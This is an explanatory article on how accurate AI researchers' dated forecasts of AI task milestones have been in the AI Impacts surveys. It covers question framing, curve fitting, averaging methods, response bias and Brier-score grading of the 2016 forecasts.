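# How accurate dated forecasts of AI milestones are, and why subjective tasks are hard to date

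## What task forecasts are and how their accuracy is measured

A task forecast is an estimate of the probability that an AI system will be able to do a described task, such as translating a text or winning at poker, by a certain date. It is narrower than a prediction of general human-level AI, and people can usually check it sooner. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has collected a large set of these forecasts through four surveys of AI researchers since 2016.

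AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the wording of the first round. Respondents saw a task, such as "Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee", and entered the number of years until they expected it to have a small chance (10%), an even chance (50%) and a high chance (90%) of being feasible. The median answers for laundry were 2, 5.5 and 10 years. Respondents completed the survey in May and June 2016, so these answers correspond to mid-2018, the end of 2021 and mid-2026.

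Half of the respondents answered the question in reverse, giving the chance that the same task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. In practice the wording shifts the dates, although the answers to both versions are points on one curve of rising probability over time, and a consistent person would draw the same curve either way.

### Who answered, and about which tasks

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first round of the survey. The team contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. In 2022, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at the same two conferences and got 738 respondents, according to its *FAQ* on the survey method.

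The October 2023 round was much larger. AI Impacts collected 20,066 email addresses of authors from six venues, about 1,600 of which did not work, and offered participants $50 each. It received responses from 2,778 people, 15% of those it could reach, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). A fourth round ran in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, with 1,580 respondents left for analysis after people invited by mistake were excluded.

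The 2016 list had 32 tasks. AI Impacts has kept the wording almost unchanged, so a task's expected date can be compared across survey rounds. By 2023 the list had grown to 39, with additions such as installing the electrical wiring in a new home and building a payment processing site from scratch. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) note in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they kept all 32 original tasks, whether or not they would have judged them already achieved. Some respondents in 2023 may therefore have been forecasting dates for tasks that AI could already do.

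Each respondent gets four tasks at random, so each date is based on far fewer people than the full sample. In 2023, each task received around 250 answers. In 2016, each received between 24 and 52, and the laundry date is based on thirty people, divided between the two wordings. A handful of unusual answers could move a date like that by a year or more.

The respondents know AI research, but AI Impacts does not claim that they have special forecasting skill, and it wants readers to treat the results as "rough estimates". In the 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues said they were curious how accurate the answers would be. Many of the milestones were predicted to occur within the next decade, so they expected the outcomes to show how reliable individual experts are.

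### What "feasible" means

AI Impacts counts a task as feasible if at least one of the best-resourced labs could, in under a year, build a system that does it. It told respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to.

"Feasible" is a weaker condition than "has been done". Suppose a lab starts work on a laundry-folding robot in January and shows a working one in November. By the survey's definition, the task was feasible in January at the latest. It may have been feasible years earlier, if the lab could have built the robot then but spent its money on something else. "Is in use" is a stronger condition than either, because a machine that works in a laboratory must also be cheap enough, safe enough and legal before a shop will install it. A forecast that laundry folding will be feasible by the end of 2021 therefore does not imply that clothing stores will have folding robots in 2022.

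The definition makes a forecast hard to score when nobody has demonstrated the task. A convincing demonstration shows that a task is feasible now, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it isn't. For example, one task on the list is to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players have played in their lives. A lab might well be able to do this and see no reason to try. The scorer then has to guess what a rich lab could have managed with a year's work, and two careful scorers can guess differently.

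Respondents may not have kept to the definition either. A separate survey question asked about the automation of all human occupations, and respondents gave dates decades later than seemed consistent with their other answers. In the 2024 paper, Grace and colleagues suggested as one possible explanation that some people answered about adoption, despite the question's wording. If so, respondents may have done the same with the tasks, though nobody can tell from the answers alone.

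The survey's sample is also somewhat mismatched to its definition of feasibility, which depends on what the best-resourced labs could do. The people with the clearest view of that are employed by those labs, but in the 2016 round 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry. Portfolio.hu reports that the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the fourth round, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names.

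### Why a single date is hard to check

Summaries of the surveys usually reduce the three numbers to one. The abstract of the 2017 paper gives the dates "by 2024" for AI translating languages and "by 2026" for AI writing high-school essays. Each date is the year in which the averaged probability curve reaches 50%, though a reader could easily take it for a deadline. The task is forecast to be as likely to become feasible before that year as to become feasible later or never. AI becoming able to write the essays in 2019 or in 2035 would not contradict the forecast.

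Much of the information in a forecast is in its 10% and 90% dates. In 2016, the median forecasts for assembling any LEGO set from its instructions were 5, 10 and 15 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. For working out the physical laws of a virtual world, they were 5, 10 and 20 years. If neither task were feasible by 2031, the LEGO forecast would look poor because its 90% date would have arrived, while the forecast about physical laws would still be five years from its own.

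Because each respondent's forecast consists of only three points, an analyst has to fit a curve through them to estimate the probability for a year in between. To describe what researchers as a group expect, the analyst has to combine many such curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. Someone must also decide whether the task has become feasible. Forecasting contests normally have written rules for this, called resolution criteria, but the survey's task descriptions mostly lack them.

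Even when each task has a probability of being feasible by a fixed date, and a yes or no result once that date has passed, accuracy can only be measured over a batch of forecasts. A single result proves little, since an event with a 30% chance happens quite often.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about seven in ten of them happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. The Brier score reflects both. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0.

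In a hypothetical example, three forecasters in 2016 each estimated the chance that each of four tasks would be feasible by 2026. Tasks A and B were feasible by then, but C and D were not.

| Task | Feasible by 2026? | Ruth | Sam | Tove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes (1) | 50% | 90% | 30% |
| B | yes (1) | 50% | 70% | 20% |
| C | no (0) | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| D | no (0) | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Brier score | | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.285 |

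Ruth is off by 0.5 every time, so her score, the average of her squared gaps, is 0.25. Sam's gaps are 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Their squares are 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.20, and dividing by four gives a score of 0.05. Tove's gaps are 0.7, 0.8, 0.1 and 0. Their squares are 0.49, 0.64, 0.01 and 0, which add up to 1.14 and give a score of 0.285.

Ruth's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because she gave each of the four tasks a 50% chance and half of them became feasible. But they are useless to anyone who wants to know whether A will arrive before C, because she gave both the same probability. Tove ranked both tasks that became feasible above both that didn't, but her probabilities were far too low, averaging 15% when 50% of the tasks became feasible. Her score is worse than Ruth's, even though she knew something about the order that Ruth did not. A survey can fail in either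 way. Raising all of Tove's probabilities would make her forecasts useful, but a similar adjustment wouldn't help Ruth's, because all four tasks would still have the same probability.

(Four forecasts are of course too few to judge anyone's calibration. Sam said 90% once, and a single success is consistent with 90% and also with 60%. Even with 32 tasks, only a few will fall near any given probability.)

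What Ruth did, as it happens, was to make the base-rate forecast. This gives every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that came true. It serves as a yardstick because a raw Brier score is hard to read without one. If a share *b* of the tasks come true, a forecaster who gives every task the same probability *p* scores

*b*(1 − *b*) + (*p* − *b*)².

The second term is the penalty for poor calibration, and it is zero when *p* equals *b*. The base-rate forecast therefore scores *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 when half of the tasks are achieved but only 0.09 when nine in ten are. A score of 0.15 would be respectable in the first case but poor in the second, so comparing the Brier scores of two surveys that asked about different tasks makes little sense.

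A forecaster who gives every task the same probability cannot score better than *b*(1 − *b*), so beating the base-rate forecast requires telling the tasks apart. The base-rate forecast has a slight advantage because it uses the share *b*, which the forecaster had to guess because it is known only afterwards. Losing to it narrowly therefore doesn't mean a forecaster did badly. But experts can lose to simple rules by much more. In 2017 Grace and colleagues cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long-running study of political forecasts, in which experts did worse than simple statistical extrapolation.

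Some of the 32 tasks in the surveys also depend on the same advances. Better language models made it easier for AI to write a history essay, answer factual questions and produce short Python programs. If forecasters failed to anticipate that improvement, they will have been wrong about all three tasks, and their one mistake counts as three errors in the score.

### Why an early score is incomplete

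In 2016 respondents expected 20 of the 32 tasks to reach a 50% chance by the middle of 2026. They gave later dates for the other 12, including 2049 for a *New York Times* bestseller and 2059 for publishable research in mathematics.

If a task forecast for 2049 is already feasible in 2026, an observer can tell that the forecast was too late. If the task is not yet feasible, the observer has to wait at least 23 years to learn whether the forecast was too early. Suppose two tasks are both forecast for 2049, and one becomes feasible in 2025 and the other in 2075. The first forecast is 24 years too late and the second is 26 years too early, so the errors nearly cancel. In 2026, however, only the first error is known, and averaging over resolved forecasts alone makes the forecasters seem to have badly underestimated AI.

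Scoring probabilities instead of dates partly solves this problem. At any given time, each task is either feasible or not, and each respondent's curve gives a probability that it is, so all 32 tasks can be included in the Brier score. However, the score tests only the early part of each curve. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put the median chance of the bestseller task being feasible within ten years at 1%. If no AI system could do it by 2026, that forecast has a squared error of 0.0001, which is close to perfect but provides almost no evidence about whether 2049 is a good guess.

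### Three kinds of task

The tasks on AI Impacts' list differ a good deal in what it would take to agree that a machine has succeeded. Whether a task is feasible is close to a plain fact for some of them, but the discussion so far has treated it as one for all of them.

A task is objective if a measured result or a rule determines success. Two examples from the 2016 list are beating the best human players of the video game StarCraft 2 at least half of the time and matching the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students. Observers may disagree about the conditions of the match or contest, but once they agree on those, they can tell from the result whether the AI succeeded.

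Success at a subjective task depends on people's judgement of quality or likeness. The history essay is subjective because it must be one that "would receive high grades", and teachers grade differently. The song is subjective because experienced listeners must be unable to distinguish it from a new one by Taylor Swift. A listening test would measure the likeness numerically, but the result would depend on which listeners took part and how well they knew her work.

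Other tasks are judged by public reception, which can be counted but depends on what buyers or listeners choose. The survey includes producing a song good enough to reach the US Top 40 and a novel or short story good enough to reach the *New York Times* bestseller list. Chart positions are public, but they don't establish whether a song was good enough to chart, since a good song can fail without promotion and a weak one can climb because people are curious about how it was made. They are even less conclusive under the definition of "feasible", which requires only that a lab could produce such a song, because a lab that could may never release one.

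Many task descriptions mix objective and subjective criteria. The phone-banking task requires a system to serve customers as well as human operators do, "without annoying customers more than humans". In mathematics research, the validity of a proof is objective, but whether a top journal would publish it depends on the judgment of editors and referees. A robot folding laundry can be timed with a stopwatch to see whether it is as fast as the median store employee, but someone has to look at the shirts to judge whether it folds as well, and the question does not specify who.

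## How wording and averaging change the forecast date

AI Impacts reduces all the answers about a task to a single year. That year depends partly on choices unrelated to AI, including how researchers word the question, describe the event, draw a curve through each respondent's three answers and combine the curves. Some of these choices barely affect the date, but others move it by decades.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

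In AI Impacts' terms, the fixed-probabilities framing asks for years, and the fixed-years framing asks for probabilities. The survey team randomly assigns each person to one framing for the whole survey, so the two groups should hold similar views, apart from chance differences.

The two groups still gave different answers. In 2016, the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group gave AI a 50% chance of producing a song good enough for the US Top 40 within ten years. In the fixed-years group, the median probability was only 27.5% at ten years and reached 50% at twenty. Similar groups of researchers therefore expected the song around 2026 or around 2036, depending on the question format.

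AI Impacts found that the fixed-years framing gave later forecasts for most tasks and occupations. It had seen the same effect in trials with paid online workers, so the cause is unlikely to be peculiar to AI researchers. The survey team called the effect consistent, but Levermore (2023), in a blog post for the research group Rethink Priorities, disagreed. He sampled ten tasks and counted five with later forecasts under fixed years, three with equal forecasts and two with earlier ones. He misclassified one of the five, transcribing speech. The fixed-years half gave it a 65% chance within ten years and the other half gave 50%, so the fixed-years forecast was earlier. The correct count is four later, three equal and three earlier.

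The effect is more consistent across the full list of 32 tasks than in his sample, though a particular task may not show it. For 24 of the tasks, one of the three median dates in the fixed-probabilities half was exactly ten years, so the forecasts can be compared directly. The fixed-years forecast was later for 15 of the 24, equal for five and earlier for four. It was also later for seven of the remaining eight.

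| Task (2016 survey) | Chance at ten years, fixed probabilities | Chance at ten years, fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| Phone banking | 90% | 40% |
| Folding laundry | 90% | 55% |
| StarCraft 2 | 90% | 70% |
| Top 40 song | 50% | 27.5% |
| Open-ended factual questions | 50% | 50% |
| Song that passes for Taylor Swift's | 50% | 60% |
| *New York Times* bestseller | 10% | 1% |

The gap is widest where the fixed-probabilities half was most confident. That half gave six tasks a 90% chance within ten years, while the fixed-years half gave all six between 40% and 70%. Of the 15 tasks that the fixed-probabilities half gave an even chance within ten years, only seven had later forecasts from the fixed-years half. Part of this pattern comes from selecting the most extreme answers. Each half had only a dozen or two people per task, so when one half gives an unusually early forecast, the other will usually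 be less extreme. But luck alone seems unlikely to produce gaps of 20 to 50 percentage points on all six tasks.

Nobody has established why the framing matters. People who have to name three years may choose years that are too close together. Another possible reason is that a respondent who doubts that AI will ever do a task can answer 0% when asked for a probability, but has to invent a year when asked for one.

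The difference can be very large for distant events. In 2016, the half of respondents given one framing put the chance that AI researchers' jobs could be automated within fifty years at 50%, while the half given the other framing put it at 10%. The surveys also ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years in one framing and within 34 years in the other.

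Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) found the effect again in *Forecasting AI Progress*, a separate survey, conducted in late 2019, of authors from the same two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2016. They describe the timelines under fixed probabilities as 57% shorter, but this figure comes from a coefficient of −0.57 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to a reduction of about 43%. They also warn that none of the significant results in their regressions would survive a correction for testing many associations at once.

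Grace and colleagues say they do not know which framing is more accurate and give the two equal weight, so the published date for a task combines two forecasts that can be far apart. Scoring only one half of the sample can make the same group of experts look more or less accurate. If laundry folding were not feasible in mid-2026, the fixed-probabilities forecast of 90% would have a squared error of 0.81, and the fixed-years forecast of 55% about 0.30. If it were feasible, the errors would be 0.01 and about 0.20.

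### Describing the event as tasks or as jobs

Changing the description of an event can move its forecast date even further. Besides HLMI, the surveys cover full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do any job better and more cheaply than human workers. The forecast dates for FAOL are generations later than those for HLMI, even though FAOL should arrive no later, since machines that can do every task can presumably do every job.

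| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues, and the last comes from Portfolio's press account, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Both dates have changed considerably between surveys, but the gap between them has always been at least 56 years. According to Portfolio, the survey team still cannot explain its size.

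Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the gap, and each would have a different implication for the dates of single tasks. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". If this explains the gap, respondents must think such a disruption quite likely. The task questions didn't include that instruction, so their dates would also reflect the risk of disruption. That risk would hardly matter for a task expected within five years, but it could considerably delay the dates for writing a bestseller or doing mathematics research.

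The order of the questions is another possible explanation. Respondents were asked about FAOL only after dating the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after naming an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. In the task section, someone who has just considered publishable theorems may likewise give a later date for a pop song. Choosing the tasks at random stops this effect from favouring any one task, but it makes the answers noisier. If thinking about hard cases does make people more cautious, a question that spells out the difficult parts of a task should also get later dates than a short one.

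Respondents may also have pictured different work. Based on testing the questions, Grace and colleagues suggest that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The description of a single task can also be ambiguous. The survey question about writing a bestseller doesn't specify whether the AI system has help from an editor, and a forecaster who imagines it working alone will give a later date than one who imagines an editor helping.

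The remaining suggestion is that respondents confused feasibility with adoption, which would make their dates too late for any task that takes a long time to get from the laboratory into use, such as phone banking. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make the same mistake in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mainly by language models. They describe the FAOL estimate as requiring economic deployment, although the question told respondents, "Think feasibility, not adoption."

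If people treat tasks the way they treat occupations, all four explanations would make task dates later than a strict reading of the question warrants. AI Impacts says it is unclear whether people do this or answer more as they do for HLMI. It also warns against comparing dates across the two sets of questions. If "AI researcher" appears later than "math research" on a timeline, the gap may come from asking about a whole job rather than a task, not from AI research being harder for machines than mathematics.

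Making a milestone easier to reach may have little effect on its forecast date. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues gave new respondents an easier definition of machine intelligence than the one used in 2016. Machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, rather than every task, and only had to beat the median person paid to do each one. The averaged forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060, while the same method of averaging gives 2058 for the harder 2016 definition. Different people answered in the two years, so their views may have differed, but the later date for the easier target suggests that many respondents don't read definitions closely.

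Most people who use these results see only one of the two dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. He recommends pooling the two sets of answers, which in his analysis puts the 50% date at 2073. Pooling removes the temptation to pick the more convenient date, but the result is a compromise between contradictory answers and doesn't explain why they differ.

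### Drawing a curve through three answers

Any pooling of the answers requires a full probability curve for each respondent, because half of the sample gave years and the other half gave probabilities, and the two cannot be averaged together. Comparing surveys raises the same difficulty, because "within ten years" meant by 2026 in the first survey and by 2033 in the third.

AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution, a common choice for modelling waiting times. Its curve shows the chance that the event has happened by each date, which starts at zero on the day of the survey, rises, and levels off towards 100%. Two numbers determine the curve. The shape controls how tightly the probability bunches around the middle, and the scale stretches the curve along the time axis. For each respondent, a program searches for the shape and scale that bring the curve closest to the three stated points.

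A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two points but generally not three. For example, a respondent who gave the median answers for the top-forty song would put the probability that it is feasible at 10% at five years, 50% at ten and 90% at twenty. A gamma curve with a shape of 4.5 and a scale of 2.4 years passes almost exactly through the first two points. However, it reaches 90% after about 17.6 years and about 95% at year twenty, which leaves about a 5% chance that the song is still infeasible then, compared with the respondent's 10%.

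In practice the program does not have to hit any of the points exactly. It minimises the sum of the squared gaps

Σ(*p* − *q*)²,

where *p* is the probability the respondent stated and *q* is the curve's value at the same point. Adamczewski found that this usually gives an acceptable fit, but that in more than 15% of cases the fit is extremely poor. The curve then passes close to two of the points and misses the other badly. In the examples he shows, the missed point is always the 10% or the 90% one. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%.

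Squared error permits this because it depends only on the size of the gap. Moving from 90% to 99.98% adds about 0.01 to the sum, the same as moving from 50% to 60%. But the first error changes the odds from 9 to 1 to several thousand to 1, while the second changes them only from even to 3 to 2. Someone who sees a 10% chance of failure believes something very different from someone who has practically ruled failure out.

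Adamczewski therefore argues for a different measure of misfit, the log loss:

−Σ[*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)].

Like squared error, this loss is lowest when *q* equals *p*, but it rises steeply when the curve comes close to 0% or 100% and the respondent's answer does not. Changing 90% to 99.98% raises the loss about 0.53 above its minimum, while changing 50% to 60% raises it about 0.02, so the first error adds about 26 times as much to the loss.

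Log loss gives better compromises, but a gamma curve still cannot match three arbitrary points. Adamczewski also replaced the gamma with flexible curves that pass through all three. He developed these curves himself and their mathematics is proprietary, but he has published the fitted curves for the survey. He points out that the original analysts never justified the gamma, and he knows of no strong reason to prefer it.

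Neither change made much difference to the combined forecast. This may be because most of the individual fits were already good enough, though Adamczewski says he does not fully understand why the effect is so small. His finding applies to the 2023 survey, which had hundreds of answers per question. The 2016 task dates rest on far fewer answers, so four or five badly fitted curves could matter more.

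The gamma curve also always approaches 100% eventually, however well it is fitted, so it cannot represent people who believe a milestone will never be reached. Zhang and colleagues note that some respondents may believe machines will never reach human level. Others may likewise doubt that a machine will ever write a bestseller.

### Averaging people who disagree

Once every respondent has a curve, the analyst combines the curves, usually by taking the mean or the median. In a hypothetical example, Ines expects AI to write a good history essay soon, and Karl expects it to take decades. Lena, whose answers arrive later, expects a date between theirs.

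| Chance that the essay is feasible by | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 50% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| Karl | 0% | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| Mean of Ines and Karl | 25% | 46% | 54.5% | 75% |
| Lena | 2% | 15% | 50% | 95% |
| Mean of all three | 17% | 36% | 53% | 82% |
| Median of all three | 2% | 15% | 50% | 95% |

The mean of Ines's and Karl's probabilities reaches 50% at about year 15. Ines thinks the essay will almost certainly be feasible by then, and Karl gives it a chance well under 10%, so neither of them believes the group's figure of 50%. Using the median wouldn't change this, because the median of two numbers is the same as their mean.

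Lena's answer is the middle one in every column, so the median curve is hers, and Ines and Karl could give far more extreme answers without changing it. The mean takes everyone's answers into account, but its flat curve suggests a group of very uncertain people, even though Ines is quite sure of her view. A reader could not tell from either line in the table that Ines and Karl disagree.

The two 50% dates in the example are close, at about year 18 for the mean and year 20 for the median. The difference is larger at the ends, where the median is lower in the early years and higher in the late ones. The median therefore gives a more confident forecast, with most of the probability in fewer years. Adamczewski found this pattern in every comparison he made with the 2023 data, including HLMI, FAOL and four occupations.

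An analyst could also average each person's 50% date instead of averaging the probabilities for each year. For Ines and Karl that gives (5 + 50) ÷ 2 = 27.5 years, although the mean of their probabilities reaches 50% at year 15. With real answers, a few enormous numbers pull the mean far above the median. In 2023 the median fixed-probabilities answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years and the mean was 1,310. For FAOL the median was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000. Extreme answers have little effect on the median, and it gives the same curve whether the analyst takes it over probabilities or over years. Adamczewski prefers the median for that convenience.

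Zhang and colleagues instead fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, then drew the group's curve from the median shape and the median scale. They cite evidence that this produces more accurate forecasts, and outliers affect it less than the mean. But the two medians are taken separately, so they can come from different people, and the group's average can be far from most members' averages. Suppose that three respondents have shapes of 2, 5 and 5 and scales of 5, 2 and 5 years. The average waiting time under a gamma curve is the shape multiplied by the scale, so theirs are 10, 10 and 25 years. Both medians are 5, which gives the group an average of 25 years even though two of its three members have averages of 10.

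The choice of method can shift the forecast date for a single task by years. For the 2016 answers about writing a *New York Times* bestseller, Grace and colleagues averaged the probabilities and got a 50% date of 2049, while Zhang and colleagues' reanalysis gave 2059. For beating professional testers at all Atari games, the median answers in both framings gave a 50% date of 2026, ten years away, while the reanalysis gave late 2033. The two methods nearly agree on the best-known date, the one for HLMI (2061 and 2058), but this does not guarantee that they agree on other milestones.

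Statisticians have proposed many other ways to combine probabilities, including the geometric mean of odds, a prominent method that gives more weight to extreme forecasts. The ordinary mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and replacing the 1% with 0.1% only lowers it to 5.05%, even though one forecast is now ten times lower. The geometric mean of odds falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski could not apply it directly to the survey because many of the curves contain values of almost exactly 0% or 100%, and a single such value can decide the result. When he capped the extremes to make the method work, he found that the ordinary mean behaves roughly as if every forecast below 10% had been raised to 10% and every forecast above 90% lowered to 90%.

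Adamczewski rates the impact of switching from mean to median on the forecast date as high, but he has "very low" confidence that the switch is an improvement. He has high confidence that flexible curves are an improvement, though he rates their numerical impact as minimal.

He is more confident that any summary should show the disagreement. In his pooled 2023 forecast for the automation of all tasks or occupations, the median is a 20% chance by 2048, but the middle half of respondents range from 1% to 60%. For 2080 and 2100, the answers on FAOL form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%, so a mean or median between them would describe few respondents.

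Earlier graphs of the results showed a narrow band around the average. The band shows how precisely the survey measured the average, but a casual reader could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion. It shrinks as more people reply, even if they disagree. Respondents may also underestimate the disagreement. In 2016 more than half guessed that they differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher on the timing of HLMI, and in 2023 44% did.

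### Who replied

An average also depends on who answers the survey, and most of the people invited do not. The response rate for the AI Impacts surveys had fallen by half, to 10%, by December 2024. Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 researchers in 2019 and received 524 responses, or about 20%. Their forecasts come from only 296 of these, mainly because 214 people skipped the forecasting questions. Zhang and colleagues also excluded 12 people whose probabilities did not rise over time.

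A low response rate doesn't bias a survey if respondents and non-respondents hold similar views. Researchers can compare the two groups only on characteristics they can observe. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates in 2023. Zhang and colleagues found no worrying bias in 2019, although their respondents had published less influential work than non-respondents and were more likely to be in academia. These checks can't show whether people who expect rapid AI progress are more likely to answer a survey about it.

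Forecasts do differ by where respondents studied. In 2016, the combined forecast for HLMI was 30 years among respondents who had studied in Asia and 74 years among those who had studied in North America. In 2023, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia still expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Zhang and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in 2019. The reason is unclear, but the mix of respondents can evidently affect the result. When only a few dozen people answer about a task, the date could shift because a handful more of them happen to be from one region.

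Changes in the mix of respondents also make it hard to tell whether researchers have changed their minds between surveys. Asking the same people again avoids the problem, and Zhang and colleagues tried this in 2019. They wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016, received 84 replies, and could match 49 people's answers across the two surveys. This group's 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 in the 2016 survey to 2076 in the 2019 survey.

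The group's date moved 14 years later after three years of progress in AI, but with only 49 people the difference is not statistically significant. The group was also not quite typical of the first survey. Of the people who answered again, 14% had undergraduate degrees from Asia, compared with 29% of those who did not answer again. This difference may have made the group's date later than average, but it cannot explain why the date moved, since the same people answered both times.

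Zhang and colleagues also found no statistically significant correlation between their new respondents' dates for human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and their dates for individual tasks. If each researcher had a settled view of how fast AI was moving, those who expected HLMI soon should also have given early dates for the tasks involving songs, essays and robots. Each person dated only three tasks, so the test may have missed a weak link. Still, a researcher's date for HLMI seems to be a poor guide to the same person's date for a task such as writing a song.

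## How accurate the dated task forecasts have been

The 2016 task forecasts looked fairly accurate when a grader checked them after six and a half years, but the 2022 forecasts looked inaccurate within a year. Both assessments depend on a few tasks, and on how much credit a forecaster deserves for getting the overall pace right but the order of the tasks wrong.

### Levermore's score for the 2016 survey

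Levermore graded the 2016 forecasts in February 2023. He used only the half of the sample that had given dates for fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, because the other half had given no probabilities for any date before 2026. For each of the 32 tasks, he took the median date at each probability and judged whether AI could do the task.

He counted a task as feasible only if somebody had publicly done it, so he thinks his count is probably too low. Because the survey gives a lab a year to build a system, he read the forecasts at 5.5 years after the survey instead of 6.5.

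By that count, AI had achieved ten of the 32 tasks. He was 90% confident that the true number was between 7 and 15. The experts had expected about nine, which he calculated by estimating by eye the probability they gave each task of being achieved within 5.5 years and adding these up. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, and he concluded that the experts had done "a fairly good job".

He also tested whether the experts were too optimistic or too pessimistic overall by lengthening or shortening every forecast wait and scoring the forecasts again. The last column of the table shows the results of repeating his test with a finer method. That column and the other recalculated figures below use the dates and rulings in his table, but he did not calculate them.

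| Change to every wait | Levermore's score | Recalculated score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times longer | 0.27 | 0.231 |
| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 | 0.218 |
| None | 0.21 | 0.216 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 | 0.222 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 | 0.246 |

His summary gives 0.26 for the first row. The finer method draws a straight line between a task's stated points, starting from 0% on the day of the survey, and keeps the probability at 90% after the last date. Levermore instead rounded each forecast down to the last stated point that had passed. A task with a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at ten therefore counted as 10% at 5.5 years, whereas a straight line gives 24%.

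The experts' own dates score best under both methods, which supports Levermore's conclusion that they had the general pace about right. However, the recalculated scores barely change when every wait is made a fifth longer or shorter, so the test can rule out a large error in the general pace but not a moderate one.

### How much the experts knew about the order

A good overall pace is a matter of calibration. Levermore's rounded forecasts fall into three groups, which also make it possible to check discrimination.

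| Forecast at 5.5 years | Tasks | Achieved | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The 24 tasks given a 10% probability include four that had not yet reached their 10% date. Each of the six successes among the 24 has a squared error of 0.81, and each of the 18 failures has 0.01. The seven tasks at 50% have a squared error of 0.25 each, whether or not they were achieved, and the single task at 90%, winning at poker, has 0.01. The squared errors add up to 6.80, an average of 0.2125 across the 32 tasks.

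Levermore compared his score with 0.25, which a forecaster gets by answering 50% every time, and with 0.33, the expected score for random answers. The base-rate forecast, which gives every task a 31.25% probability because AI achieved that share of the tasks, is harder to beat. It scores 0.3125 × 0.6875, or 0.2148, and the experts' score was about 0.002 better.

Interpolating the experts' probabilities instead of rounding them changes their score to 0.216, which removes even that small lead. A baseline that doesn't use hindsight gives the same result. The experts' interpolated probabilities average 29%, and giving every task 29% would have scored 0.2155, so distinguishing between tasks did not improve the experts' score.

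The forecasts were higher on average for tasks that AI achieved (37%) than for tasks it did not (25%), but some confident mistakes cancelled out this gain in accuracy. The worst was an interpolated forecast of 80% that AI would beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult. Levermore ruled that AI had not done it.

For grouped forecasts, it is possible to split the Brier score into parts:

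Brier score = *b*(1 − *b*) + *C* − *D*.

The first term is the base-rate score. *C*, the penalty for poor calibration, is the average squared gap between a task's forecast and the share of its group that came true. *D*, the credit for discrimination, is the average squared gap between that share and *b*, the share of all tasks that came true. For the rounded forecasts, *C* is 0.018 and *D* is 0.021, so the credit slightly exceeds the penalty.

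Nearly three-quarters of the credit comes from the poker task. Without it, the experts score 0.219 on the remaining 31 tasks and the base-rate forecast scores 0.206. A single disputed ruling can also reverse the comparison. Levermore decided that AI could not yet write a history essay that would get high marks, which the experts had given a 10% chance after rounding. If he had decided that it could, the experts would have scored 0.2375 and the base-rate forecast 0.2256.

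Rounding accounts for some of the calibration penalty. A quarter of the tasks in the 10% group were achieved, but their interpolated probabilities average 17%, so the experts' error was smaller than it appears in the table.

To test discrimination, Levermore reassigned the forecasts to the tasks at random. The shuffled forecasts scored 0.31, worse than the real forecasts' 0.21, and he took this as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would advance fastest. But he shuffled only once, and that shuffle scored worse than the average over all possible shuffles, which is about 0.27. Roughly one shuffle in nine scores at least as well as the real forecasts did. The evidence that the experts knew the order is therefore quite weak, though any panel would find it hard to do convincingly better than chance with 32 tasks, many of them related.

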